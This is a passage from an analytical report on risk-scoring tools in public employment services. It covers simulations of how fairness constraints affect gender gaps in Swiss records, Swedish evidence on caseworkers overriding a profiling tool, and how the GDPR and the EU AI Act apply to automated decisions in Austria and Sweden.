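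A recession could violate several assumptions at once. People from previously secure industries would register, and everyone's prospects would get worse. Zezulka and Genin don't see this as an objection, because they want to know the effect of the policy with everything else unchanged. That makes sense for deciding whether the policy caused a change in the gap. It is less helpful to an employment service choosing a rule that also has to work in bad years, since a course might help some groups much less when there are few vacancies.

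### The same scores under two rules

Zezulka and Genin (2023), in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness*, first worked through the method for an imaginary employment service. Women make up half of its jobseekers. Care duties fall on 60% of the women and 20% of the men, and a fifth of each group has a high level of education. Each person's chance of long-term unemployment is

0.5 + 0.3 × (care duties) − 0.2 × (high education) − 0.2 × (programme)

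where each item in brackets is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. Gender matters only because more women have care duties. At first the service gives places to 40% of people at random. It then trains a logistic regression on gender, care duties and education, and allocates the places by score. The highest-risk-first rule takes the top 40% of scores. The middle-band rule considers people between the 30th and 70th percentiles, with a lottery to reduce their number.

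| Allocation | Women | Men | Gap | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56% | 44% | 12 points | 50% |
| Highest-risk-first | 52% | 48% | 4 points | 50% |
| Middle-band | 58% | 41% | 17 points | 49% |

Both rules use the same scores, so any fairness measure computed from the scores alone is the same for both. But the highest-risk-first rule cuts the gap to a third of its size, because it gives every place to someone with care duties. The middle-band rule widens the gap by almost half, because it excludes women with care duties and little education, whose scores are too high.

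The middle-band rule's overall rate is slightly lower only because it gives places to more people, about 43%. The programme takes 20 points off everyone's risk, so the total depends only on the number of places. The rule also keeps men with care duties and little education in the band but drops women with the same file, although their real risk is equal. This unjustified difference accounts for only part of the wider gap. If the service dropped these men as well and kept places for exactly 40% of people, the gap would still be about 15 points.

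### Simulating the policies on Swiss records

For the 2024 study, Zezulka and Genin used the Swiss records from 2003. They kept only the German-speaking cantons, because the other language regions assigned programmes differently. That left 64,296 people. They trained the models on half of the records and simulated the policies on the other half, 32,148 people. Each person could be assigned to one of six programmes or to none. The study defined long-term unemployment as twelve continuous months of unemployment after the programme began, or after an estimated start date for people who had no programme.

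Zezulka and Genin first estimated how each person would fare under each option. They used a method called double-robust machine learning, which gives each person i a value for each programme d:

Γ(i, d) = μ(d, xᵢ) + 1[Dᵢ = d] × (Yᵢ − μ(d, xᵢ)) / e(d, xᵢ)

Here μ is the predicted risk under programme d, and e is the predicted chance that someone with this file gets that programme. 1[Dᵢ = d] equals 1 if the person took the programme and 0 otherwise. The second part of the formula corrects the prediction using people who took the programme, and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to take it. The average over many people is right if either the risk model or the model of programme choice is right.

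Individual values can fall far outside the 0 to 1 range of a risk. If a man had a 5% chance of getting a computer course, took it and stayed unemployed when his predicted risk of doing so was 40%, his value is 0.4 + 0.6/0.05 = 12.4. Zezulka and Genin therefore smoothed the values with a regression forest, which averages them over people with similar files.

They trained three versions of the risk score. All three used 29 inputs, including gender and citizenship, but left out caseworkers' assessments. One was an ordinary logistic regression with its weights kept small. The other two also limited the influence of gender, to bring them close to statistical parity or equal opportunity. The gaps in the table are women's figures minus men's when everyone scoring above 0.5 is flagged.

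| Score | Accuracy | Gap in share flagged | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 64.4% | 11.6 points | 17.3 points | 6.2 points |
| Statistical parity | 64.4% | 4.1 points | 7.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Equal opportunity | 64.5% | 1.9 points | 4.4 points | −1.4 points |

An auditor who saw only this table would reject the unconstrained score because it is no more accurate than the others and has the largest gap on every measure.

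The simulation then ordered people either from highest to lowest risk or with the 30th to 70th risk percentiles first and everyone else after them in random order. It assigned them in that order until the programmes were full, giving each person either the available option with the best estimated outcome or a random programme. Zezulka and Genin also simulated programmes two to five times larger. The increase matters most for vocational, computer and language courses, which together had places for only 5% of the people in the simulation, while job-search programmes had places for 18%.

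### What the constrained scores did to women

These are the rates of long-term unemployment when the service used the highest-risk-first rule and gave each person the best available programme. Some gaps differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rates beside them because of rounding.

| Places and score | Everyone | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in 2003 | 41.4% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points |
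| Same places, unconstrained | 38.6% | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| Same places, statistical parity | 38.6% | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 points |
| Same places, equal opportunity | 38.6% | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
| Five times the places, unconstrained | 34.6% | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
| Five times the places, statistical parity | 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.3% | 2.6 points |
| Five times the places, equal opportunity | 34.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |

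The unconstrained score led to the smallest gap, and the score that looked fairest to the auditor led to the largest. Women in these records had a higher risk than men. The constraints pushed women's scores towards men's, so the service underestimated women's risk and gave both groups similar numbers of good places. Both groups then improved by similar amounts, and the gap stayed about the same. With the unconstrained score, women got more of the good places, and most programmes were also slightly more effective for them.

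Zezulka and Genin conclude that the fairness constraints undermine efforts to reduce both overall long-term unemployment and the gender gap, but their figures support only the claim about the gap. The overall rate is the same with and without the constraints, and with five times as many training places it is 0.1 points lower with them. The constraints mostly moved help from women to men. With five times as many places, about 160 more women and 180 fewer men became long-term unemployed under the equal opportunity score than under the unconstrained one.

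With the existing training places, the differences are small. Equal opportunity made the gap 0.2 points wider than it was in 2003, but with this many women and men, the gap has a standard error of about half a point from chance alone. Comparisons between two simulated policies are more reliable because they involve the same people, but Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that they didn't account for uncertainty in the estimated effects. The results for larger programmes are better evidence that the constraints favoured men.

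Equalising scores doesn't always backfire. In the lending model of Valdrighi and colleagues, the bank accepts people with high scores and the disadvantaged group's scores are low, so giving more weight to fairness means accepting more of that group. Under a rule that helps the highest-risk people first, the disadvantaged group's scores are high and bring it more help, so equalising the scores takes help away. The same constraint can therefore help or harm the disadvantaged group, depending on whether a high score indicates need or merit.

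The study also doesn't test removing gender from the model. Every score, including the constrained ones, used gender as an input. A model without gender might produce results between the unconstrained and constrained ones, but how close they came to either would depend on the proxies for gender, and 29 inputs offer fewer of those than the 157 in the German models. In the closest follow-up, Bearth and colleagues judged fairness only by how evenly groups got each programme and set no limit on places, so it is still unknown how removing gender would affect the Swiss gender gap.

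### The middle-band rule and the choice of programme

The middle-band rule was no more efficient than the highest-risk-first rule. With the unconstrained score and the best programme for each person, both rules produced the same overall rate, 38.6% with the existing places and 34.6% with five times as many. The middle-band rule's gender gap was slightly larger, at 3.4 points against 3.2 with the existing places and 1.2 against 0.9 with five times as many. With random programmes and the existing places, its overall rate was slightly worse, at 40.2% against 40.0%.

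This weakens the Austrian case for holding back help from people with the poorest prospects. If training had done little for them, the service should have gained by moving places to people in the middle band. Zezulka and Genin also found that the risk scores tended to overestimate how often people would become long-term unemployed under the programme that suited them best, so a high score isn't good evidence that training won't help someone. But the simulated rule is milder than the Austrian plan, because it moved people outside the band to the back of the queue and didn't send anyone to an outside provider.

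The overall rates do not show differences within groups. The highest-risk-first rule closed the gender gap faster among married foreigners, who tend to have the worst prospects, while the middle-band rule did slightly better for groups that were already doing well. The gap between foreigners and Swiss citizens was 15.8 points in 2003, about four times the gender gap. With the existing number of training places, the highest-risk-first rule cut it to 9.5 points and the middle-band rule to 9.7. With five times as many places, the two rules cut it to 4.6 and 5.3 points. In that last case, constraining the score for statistical parity between women and men left a gap of 6.6 points instead of 5.3, so correcting scores for one protected attribute can increase inequality in another.

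The choice of programme made much more difference than the order of the queue. These are the overall rates under the highest-risk-first rule with unconstrained scores:

| | Random programme | Best programme for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Existing places | 40.0% | 38.6% |
| Five times the places | 38.3% | 34.6% |

Choosing the best programme cut long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points with the existing places and by 3.7 points with five times as many. Expansion and better choices each make the other more effective, because choosing well achieves little once the good courses are full. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues offer a way to decide how much to spend on each. They treat the result as a function of everything a planner can change, such as the number of places and the quality of the data. Money is well divided when, for any two of these factors, the ratio of their marginal benefits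 equals the ratio of their marginal costs. If one more place does twice as much good as one more hour spent on choosing programmes but costs three times as much, the service should shift money towards choosing. The Swiss table gives results for four combinations of these factors but no costs.

The best-programme figures are probably too optimistic, because the simulation uses the same estimated outcomes to choose a programme and to measure the result. A programme whose estimate is too favourable by chance is more likely to be chosen, and the error is then counted as a gain. The fall from 41.4% to 38.6% also comes from comparing recorded outcomes with estimated ones. Comparing two simulated policies that choose programmes in the same way avoids most of these problems.

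### Reasons to doubt the Swiss forecast

The records are more than twenty years old, and most of the gains come from vocational and computer courses. Bearth and colleagues suggest that computer courses did well partly because computer skills were growing in importance and in high demand at the time. The training courses with no clear effect in the newer records of Mascolo and colleagues included language courses, basic computer skills and courses for particular industries, so some of them could still work well. But if the average is right for most courses, making them five times larger would close very little of the gender gap today. This casts doubt on the numbers more than on the method, since a service can apply the formula to its own recent records.

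Hidden confounders are harder to deal with. In the simulated half of the data, 41% of people without a programme became long-term unemployed, compared with 24% of those who took a computer course. Adjusting for recorded characteristics reduced this 17-point difference to about 11 points. Participants in language courses became long-term unemployed more often than people without a programme (48% against 41%), but after adjustment the courses are estimated to have lowered their risk by about 5 points. Caseworkers clearly picked different people for different courses. If they also relied on impressions they didn't record, part of the 11 points isn't an effect of the computer course.

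Displacement is most troubling for the simulation results with five times as many training places. In the simulation, the expansion spares about 1,300 more people from long-term unemployment, but the real number would be far lower if other jobseekers lost out as they did in the French trial. The gender gap would shrink less than predicted if newly trained women took jobs from other women, and could shrink more than predicted if they took jobs from men, though with little improvement in long-term unemployment overall.

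The simulation also assigns people to programmes without asking them what they want. Zezulka and Genin call their approach "rather paternalistic" and want later work to include jobseekers' preferences. Including them could change the forecast as well as the ethics. Suppose that in the schooling example the service offers its places to people with little schooling, but only half of the women offered a place can attend, perhaps because of childcare, and the unused places stay empty. The women's rate is then 43.2% and the men's is still 35.6%, a gap of 7.6 points, which is wider than the 6 points without training. A service would have to forecast who takes part as well as who gets an offer.

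It's also debatable whether the gender gap is the right measure, since it can shrink because men do worse. In the imaginary service, the highest-risk-first rule lowered women's rate from 56% to 52% and raised men's from 44% to 48%, without changing the total. Some people would call that fairer because it brings help to people with care duties, and others would say it only moved the harm. The twelve-month cutoff is also crude. Helping someone find work after eleven months instead of thirteen counts as a full success, while shortening a spell from three years to fourteen months counts for nothing. A service that looked only at gender would also miss the much larger gap between foreigners and citizens.

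The formula works with any other measure that a service can compute from outcomes by group, so these are reasons to run it with several measures. Zezulka and Genin also suggest that risk scores may be unnecessary. A service that already has estimates of how each person would fare under each programme could search directly for the assignment with the best distribution of outcomes, as Körtner and Bach do when they give extra weight to people who are worse off.

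### Checking the forecast after deployment

A forecast can be wrong, so Zezulka and Genin recommend designing policies that researchers can evaluate later, for example by assigning some places at random. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection that compared outcomes with and without an algorithmic tool available to decision-makers. The tool reduced harm for most groups, and most of all for historically disadvantaged ones, so the gaps narrowed. The result doesn't carry over to employment services, since child protection doesn't involve allocating limited training places. But an employment service could run the same kind of comparison, with and without scores, and see whether its gender gap changed as the formula predicted.

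Such a trial would also test the service's assumption in the formula about how decisions change once people see the scores. Zezulka and Genin model programme choice as either random or perfect, and assume that real caseworkers fall somewhere in between. Caseworkers could do worse than random, however. For example, a caseworker under pressure to fill empty places in job-search programmes might send people to them even though the estimates suggest that these programmes raise the risk of long-term unemployment.

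## Caseworkers and the law on automated decisions

In most employment services, a caseworker sees the score and then decides. Defenders of profiling often call the caseworker a safeguard, because someone who has talked to the jobseeker can notice what the model missed. European data protection law gives the caseworker a similar role. But caseworkers can also make the allocation worse, and the best evidence on whether they help or harm it comes from Sweden.

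### The Swedish tool

Sweden's employment service introduced a profiling tool in 2020, during a reform that handed job-search help to private companies and left the service's caseworkers mainly to decide who should get it. Rambjer's *Prediction versus Discretion* (2025) describes the version used in 2022, which predicted whether a jobseeker would find work within six months without help.

The tool's 26 inputs include gender and country of birth, so it is an aware model. The others include age, disability, education, the occupation a person is looking for, earlier registrations and programmes, and five facts about the person's postcode area, such as median income and the share of residents with non-European citizenship. The service could use only data from a single database and couldn't verify what people reported about themselves. The tool therefore relied heavily on postcodes and was bad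 at telling neighbours apart.

The outcome data were also poor. Staff read a sample of case files and found that 20 to 25% contained notes about a new job or full-time studies that nobody had entered in the register. The service estimated the tool's accuracy at 68%, compared with 57% for random classification. It called this estimate conservative because it assumed that its programmes work, which would make the scores look less accurate.

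The score is the sum of two predicted probabilities, one for full-time and one for part-time work. In 2022, people with a score above 0.2 were usually left to search alone, though from September the cutoff rose with time for anyone unemployed for more than 180 days. The caseworker saw the recommendation but not the score.

| Recommendation | What the person gets | What the caseworker could do in 2022 |
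|---|---|---|
| Search alone | Online tools and a review every six months | Choose intensive support freely |
| Job-search assistance | Coaching from a private company | Depart from it, against strong advice, and record a reason |
| Intensive support | Training, education, language courses or an assessment at a local office | Leave the person to search alone |

Until April 2023, caseworkers needed a committee's approval to move someone into job-search assistance against the tool's recommendation. The service dropped that requirement when it introduced a new version of the tool, which has an accuracy of 74.9% and shows caseworkers which inputs mattered most.

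### Working out what the tool alone would have done

Jobseekers at the service's central offices book a time for a remote meeting, and the service then distributes the meetings among caseworkers. Jobseekers don't choose their caseworker, so each caseworker gets a nearly random mix of clients. Rambjer used this near-random assignment to study 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers about people who became unemployed in 2022. The sample leaves out people under 25 and those who register at local offices, who generally have worse prospects, so it includes few of the people least likely to find work.

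Because of the selective labels problem, nobody can see how the people on programmes would have fared alone. Rambjer dealt with this using a method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed to study American bail judges:

1. Pick a cutoff and take everyone with a higher score. These are the people the tool would leave to search alone.
2. For each caseworker, work out what share of these people the caseworker left to search alone, and how many of those found full-time work within six months.
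3. Fit a line through the caseworkers' figures and extend it to a caseworker who left everyone to search alone.

Suppose caseworkers who left 80% of this group to search alone saw 60% of them find work, and caseworkers who left 90% saw 59%. A straight line through those two points reaches 58% at 100%. Because each caseworker gets a nearly random set of clients, this estimates how the whole group would have fared without programmes. Rambjer repeated this for many cutoffs. The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data, but only over a short distance, since the actual caseworkers left between 71% and 97% of their clients to search alone.

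### Caseworkers against the tool

If caseworkers had always followed the tool, 91% of jobseekers would have searched for work alone. The actual figure was 87.4%, because caseworkers gave out more programme places than the tool recommended. Rambjer therefore compared the caseworkers' allocation with the tool's at the same number of places. An allocation based on need leaves the people with the best chances of finding work to search alone, so the employment rate of those who search alone measures how well the allocation ranks people.

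| Who chose the people left to search alone | Share who found full-time work within six months, compared with a random choice |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | +0.5 points |
| The tool, with the service's cutoffs | +1.8 points |
| The tool's score, with one cutoff for everyone | +2.8 points |

Caseworkers did 1.3 points worse than the tool, and only 20% of them beat it. The two methods leave different people to search alone, so the gap doesn't mean that 1.3% of people lost a job. The tool's own advantage is also modest, since a random choice would already have led to a rate of 55.6%. The service lost a full point, which is most of the loss from caseworkers' discretion, through the varying cutoffs in its allocation rule. These cutoffs moved places towards people who had been unemployed for longer and away from people at high risk who had just registered.

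Rambjer also found that caseworkers' discretion did not raise total employment, which it would have done if they had sent people to programmes that suited them. Clients of a caseworker who deviated from the tool at the average rate of 13.5% were 1.4 percentage points less likely to be in full-time work after six months than clients of one who always followed it, and they earned about 3% less. After twelve months the estimated loss of employment was about half as large and too uncertain to distinguish from zero, with data on fewer than half of the cases. Lock-in may account for part of the early loss, and a year may be too short to see the benefits of training.

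The decisions show where caseworkers and the tool disagreed. These figures come from a slightly larger sample.

| The tool recommended | Searched alone | Job-search assistance | Intensive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 |
| Job-search assistance | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 |
| Intensive support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 |

Nearly three quarters of the people the tool recommended for intensive support didn't get it, though caseworkers may not have overruled the tool in every case. Rambjer had no direct record of most decisions and counted people as searching alone if they started no programme within three months. If someone found a job before the course began, it therefore looks as if the caseworker overruled the tool.

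Caseworkers had to give a reason when they did not follow a recommendation of job-search assistance, and those reasons make them look less careless. In 502 cases, they left people to search alone because they thought their prospects were good. These people found work 6.8 percentage points more often than the random benchmark, so the caseworkers could often spot who would manage without help.

But in 1,907 cases the reason was a job the person already had or would soon start, a seat on a company's board, or help from a fund that employers and unions run for laid-off workers. These generally make someone ineligible, whatever their score. Always following the tool, the policy Rambjer uses as the comparison, would therefore put some people on programmes that the rules bar them from.

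In another 195 cases the jobseeker had turned the programme down, and these jobseekers' rate of finding work was 32 points below the benchmark. Respecting their refusals may have left people without help they needed, but this figure is not evidence that the programme would have helped them. Someone who attends a course only to avoid losing benefits may get little from it.

Rambjer suggests learning from the caseworkers who beat the tool. After six months, 42.7% of their clients were in full-time work, compared with 37.5% of the other caseworkers' clients. But the comparison is partly circular. Rambjer sorted caseworkers by how many of their clients found work while searching alone, and clients searching alone make up most of the total, so a caseworker who happened to get employable clients would land in the better group.

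### Is it bias to give immigrants more places?

Rambjer finds that the tool was substantially biased against natives, because it recommended programmes to immigrants far more often. Caseworkers reduced the difference, mostly by giving more places to natives.

| Share sent to a programme | Tool's recommendation | Caseworkers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Natives | 6.6% | 12.7% |
| Immigrants | 16.1% | 15.3% |
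| Men | 8.4% | 14.3% |
| Women | 9.7% | 12.3% |

Immigrants had worse chances of finding work, so some difference is to be expected. Rambjer's measure allows for that:

bias = p₁ × μ₁/μ − p₂ × μ₂/μ

Here p is the share of a group sent to a programme, μ₁ and μ₂ are the groups' employment rates if everyone searched for work alone, and μ is the rate for all jobseekers. The bias is zero if each group's share is inversely proportional to its employment rate. For natives and immigrants, the raw gap of 9.5 points shrinks only to about 7 points. The published figures imply that natives' chances of finding work were about a fifth better than immigrants'. By this measure, a fair tool would have recommended programmes to about 8% of immigrants, half the actual share.

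A rule that gives places to the people at highest risk first doesn't divide them in proportion to each group's average risk, because a small difference in averages can become a large one among the people with the highest scores, as with the high cutoff in Vienna. Suppose there are 100 natives, 100 immigrants and 40 places.

| | Natives | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 20% chance of finding work alone | 10 | 30 |
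| People with a 60% chance | 90 | 70 |
| Average chance | 56% | 48% |

If the service knows everyone's chance exactly and helps those with the lowest chance first, 10 natives and 30 immigrants get places. Everyone with a 20% chance is treated alike, yet the measure shows a bias of 17 points against natives. To bring it to zero, the service would have to give eight or nine of the places to natives with a 60% chance instead of immigrants with a 20% chance. A large gap on this measure can therefore mean either that the tool exaggerates immigrants' needs or that it puts people at risk of long-term unemployment first, as the government asked.

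Checking the tool's calibration would help show whether caseworkers corrected a mistake or weakened a policy that was working. If immigrants found work without help more often than natives with the same score, the tool would be overstating their need. There is reason to suspect this, because the tool can mark down a well-qualified immigrant for living in an area with low incomes and many foreign citizens. Rambjer's measure doesn't test calibration, so the Swedish results don't settle the question.

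Using the word "against" also assumes that a place benefits the person who gets it. Caseworkers' deviations from the tool's recommendations, at the average rate, lowered natives' full-time employment after six months by about 1.6 percentage points. Lock-in could explain this, since many of the natives whom caseworkers added had decent job prospects. If programmes mostly delay people's return to work, the tool helped natives by recommending fewer of them, and any unfairness was to immigrants.

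Rambjer reports that immigrants' employment didn't change, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. It is a loss of 0.9 points, with a 95% range from a loss of 3.0 to a gain of 1.1. That range overlaps heavily with the one for natives, so the study doesn't establish that natives lost more.

The tool recommended programmes slightly more often to women than to men, but caseworkers sent more men. Rambjer counts this as a new bias against women, although the same caseworkers also narrowed a different gap.

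### Tools that caseworkers ignore

A profiling tool has no effect if caseworkers disregard it. In a randomised Swiss pilot published in 2006, Behncke, Frölich and Lechner gave only some caseworkers a statistical tool for choosing programmes. Rambjer reports that employment didn't differ significantly between the groups, because caseworkers mostly didn't follow the recommendations.

The pilot is good evidence that offering caseworkers advice isn't enough, but weak evidence about whether following the advice helps. If following it raised employment by 5 percentage points and caseworkers followed it in one case out of ten, employment would be only half a point higher among clients of caseworkers with the tool, a difference few trials could detect.

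Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) studied how risk scores affect access to job-search counselling in Flanders. Rambjer credits their work with showing the value of the predictions but objects that it doesn't address how counsellors' decisions affect the outcomes. A study that ignores this effect can misjudge both the tool and the counsellors.

Swedish caseworkers seem to have ignored the tool in close cases. At the cutoff, the recommendation switched from a programme to searching for work alone, but the share of people whom caseworkers sent to programmes changed smoothly. Caseworkers' decisions matched the recommendations mostly for people far from the cutoff, whom they might have treated the same way without the tool.

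### When a decision counts as automated

How closely caseworkers follow a tool also matters legally. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example where national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health data, which many profiling tools use.

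On a narrow reading, Article 22 covers only decisions in which no human takes part. The EU's Court of Justice took a wider view in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives it draws strongly on it. Having an employee sign the refusal doesn't take the case outside Article 22. An employment service can therefore no longer rely on a caseworker's sign-off alone to keep its decisions outside the article.

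The share of recommendations that caseworkers overturn is useful but ambiguous evidence of whether they decide for themselves. Someone who agrees with a good tool 95% of the time may have thought carefully about every case, while someone who overturns a fifth of its recommendations may be doing so at random. Although the tool in the Swiss pilot achieved nothing, the pilot would probably pass the legal test easily, since the caseworkers plainly made up their own minds.

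In Sweden in 2022, the tool's influence on decisions depended on the type of support. Caseworkers departed from recommendations of intensive support so often that those decisions couldn't be called automated. But Rambjer's data contain nobody who got job-search assistance after the tool had recommended something else. For someone who wanted this private coaching, the score came close to deciding whether they got it. A caseworker could refuse the coaching but couldn't grant it without a committee.

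### The Austrian case

Austria's courts spent five years on how the law on automated decisions applied to AMAS, the three-group scoring system that the public employment service, AMS, planned to make compulsory for its advisers from January 2021.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 16 August 2020 | The data protection authority bans AMAS from 1 January 2021 unless it has a suitable legal basis by then |
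| 18 December 2020 | The Federal Administrative Court lifts the ban |
| 21 December 2023 | The Supreme Administrative Court annuls that ruling |
| 1 September 2025 | The Federal Administrative Court lifts the ban again |

*Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), sets out the authority's two grounds for the ban. First, the authority argued that a public body needs a specific law to process personal data, and that the laws AMS cited only described its general tasks. Because profiling creates new information about a person, the authority said, the law has to mention it expressly. Second, it regarded AMAS as automated decision-making under Article 22. Advisers had the last word only under internal guidelines, which outsiders couldn't enforce, and the authority thought some advisers might rely on the score alone.

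In 2020 the Federal Administrative Court rejected both grounds. It found that the law already let AMS use these data to assess people's prospects, and that the score added no new information, because a human assessor also weighs the facts. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human involvement. If busy advisers copied the score out of habit, the court considered that a failure to supervise them, separate from the question of whether the system was lawful.

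The SCHUFA judgment undermined this reading, and two weeks later the Supreme Administrative Court annulled the ruling. The lower court had to look again at what advisers would really do with the score. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, it found in 2025 that their part was substantive, for several reasons:

- an adviser always interviewed the jobseeker before assessing their prospects
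- training taught advisers to consider things that AMAS left out, such as motivation, debts and housing
- advisers could see an explanation of the result and ask a specialist in their office to check it
- the system couldn't overwrite an adviser's correction
- AMS monitored how often advisers made changes, so that it could step in if they accepted everything

The court concluded that advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" where their own assessment differed. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation without using their own judgement, but the court saw no sign that advisers would do so against clear instructions.

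This judgment concerns rules and training more than behaviour. The Swedish and Swiss evidence suggests the court was right that caseworkers don't automatically obey the algorithm. It also suggests that their independence doesn't reliably lead to better decisions, though Article 22 doesn't require better decisions.

An adviser's correction can also help or hurt the jobseeker depending on the allocation rule. PPC Land reports that in Austria, people in the group with the lowest estimated chances could still use 90 to 95% of the support on offer, but not expensive specialised training. Suppose an adviser there learns that a woman in the middle group has debts and no stable housing, and rightly lowers the estimate of her chances. That could move her into the low group and make her ineligible for the training. In Flanders, counsellors give priority to people with the poorest chances, so the same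 information would be a reason to help her sooner.

The ruling came too late to save the AMS project, which has ended for good, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The article reports that AMS had to delete all the AMAS data after the ban. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a record by the EU's agency for living and working conditions, adds that the court allowed no further ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one. Whether or not the authority appeals, the ruling matters mainly for other services that want a similar tool.

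Denmark has dealt with the problem by legislating. *Ny AI-hjemmel til kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger i beskæftigelsesindsatsen*, a presentation by KL, the association of Danish municipalities, explains that municipal employment services may use AI for profiling and for suggesting measures, but not to make decisions. The law gives the express permission that the Austrian authority found missing, but leaves open how much a caseworker may rely on a suggestion before it becomes a decision.

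### The Swedish inspection

On 5 November 2026 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, announced an inspection of the employment service's tool. Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026) lists its five questions:

- Is the use of the tool lawful?
- Is it necessary?
- How does the tool work?
- Does it involve automated decisions?
- Has the service told jobseekers how it uses their data?

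IMY acted on tips from the public and the media. Kollega, a trade union magazine, cites reports in the newspaper Aftonbladet that the tool is inaccurate, that caseworkers don't know how it works, and that lawyers at the service resigned in protest. The tool still profiles people by country of birth, gender, disability, age and education. IMY planned to begin on 24 November by sending six of its staff to spend a day going through the tool with the service. It had published no findings by early December.

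Sources disagree about whether the service tells jobseekers that it profiles them. Rambjer writes that the service tells people, when they register, that profiling is a key input to the caseworker's decision. Aftonbladet's sources say that jobseekers don't get to know that they have been profiled. Both could be true if the notice is general and nobody tells jobseekers what the tool recommended in their case. In *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI* (Lund, 2026), an IMY official says that people need to understand how an authority handles their data when AI plays a part in something as important as getting work or studying.

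The 2023 change probably helps the service on automated decisions, because caseworkers can now override the tool in any direction without a committee. IMY would still want to know how often they do. If IMY found that the tool effectively decides who gets private coaching, the service could point out that Swedish administrative law lets authorities make automated decisions. The question would then be whether that law gives jobseekers enough protection.

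The legal basis could be a weak point, as it was in Austria. In comments on a proposed law about the service's use of personal data, IMY objected that the proposal set its limits with the undefined phrase "labour market policy activities". IMY wanted a law clear enough for the service and jobseekers to know what it permits.

An IMY inquiry can have consequences before any ruling. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the Swedish social insurance agency dropped a model used to select people for benefit fraud checks after journalists and IMY investigated it.

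### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR sets few requirements for the quality of human oversight once a caseworker really makes the decision. The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without thinking. This would be difficult for caseworkers who see only a recommendation and no score, as Swedish caseworkers did in 2022.

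Under the EU AI Act, a tool that assigns people to training courses is probably high-risk, but one that only allocates job-search coaching is harder to classify. The Act's list of high-risk uses also covers deciding who is eligible for essential public services, and it's debatable whether coaching is one. Systems on the list can be exempt from the strict rules if they do only minor preparatory work, but not if they profile people. An employment service could also dispute whether a plain logistic regression is an AI system.

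Under the original Act of 2024, most duties for high-risk systems would have begun on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties for the listed uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest, in the package that led to the amendment of July 2026. The 2024 Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply. Sweden's employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen (2026), has backed proposals for national rules to supplement the Act.

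Once the duties apply, a service that uses a high-risk system to help decide about people will have to tell them so. Accounts of the Swedish tool conflict on whether people are told. A public body will also have to assess which groups such a system could harm, and how, before first using it. The Act doesn't require a forecast of employment by group, but a service could produce one from Zezulka and Genin's formula and a realistic estimate of how often its caseworkers will follow the tool.
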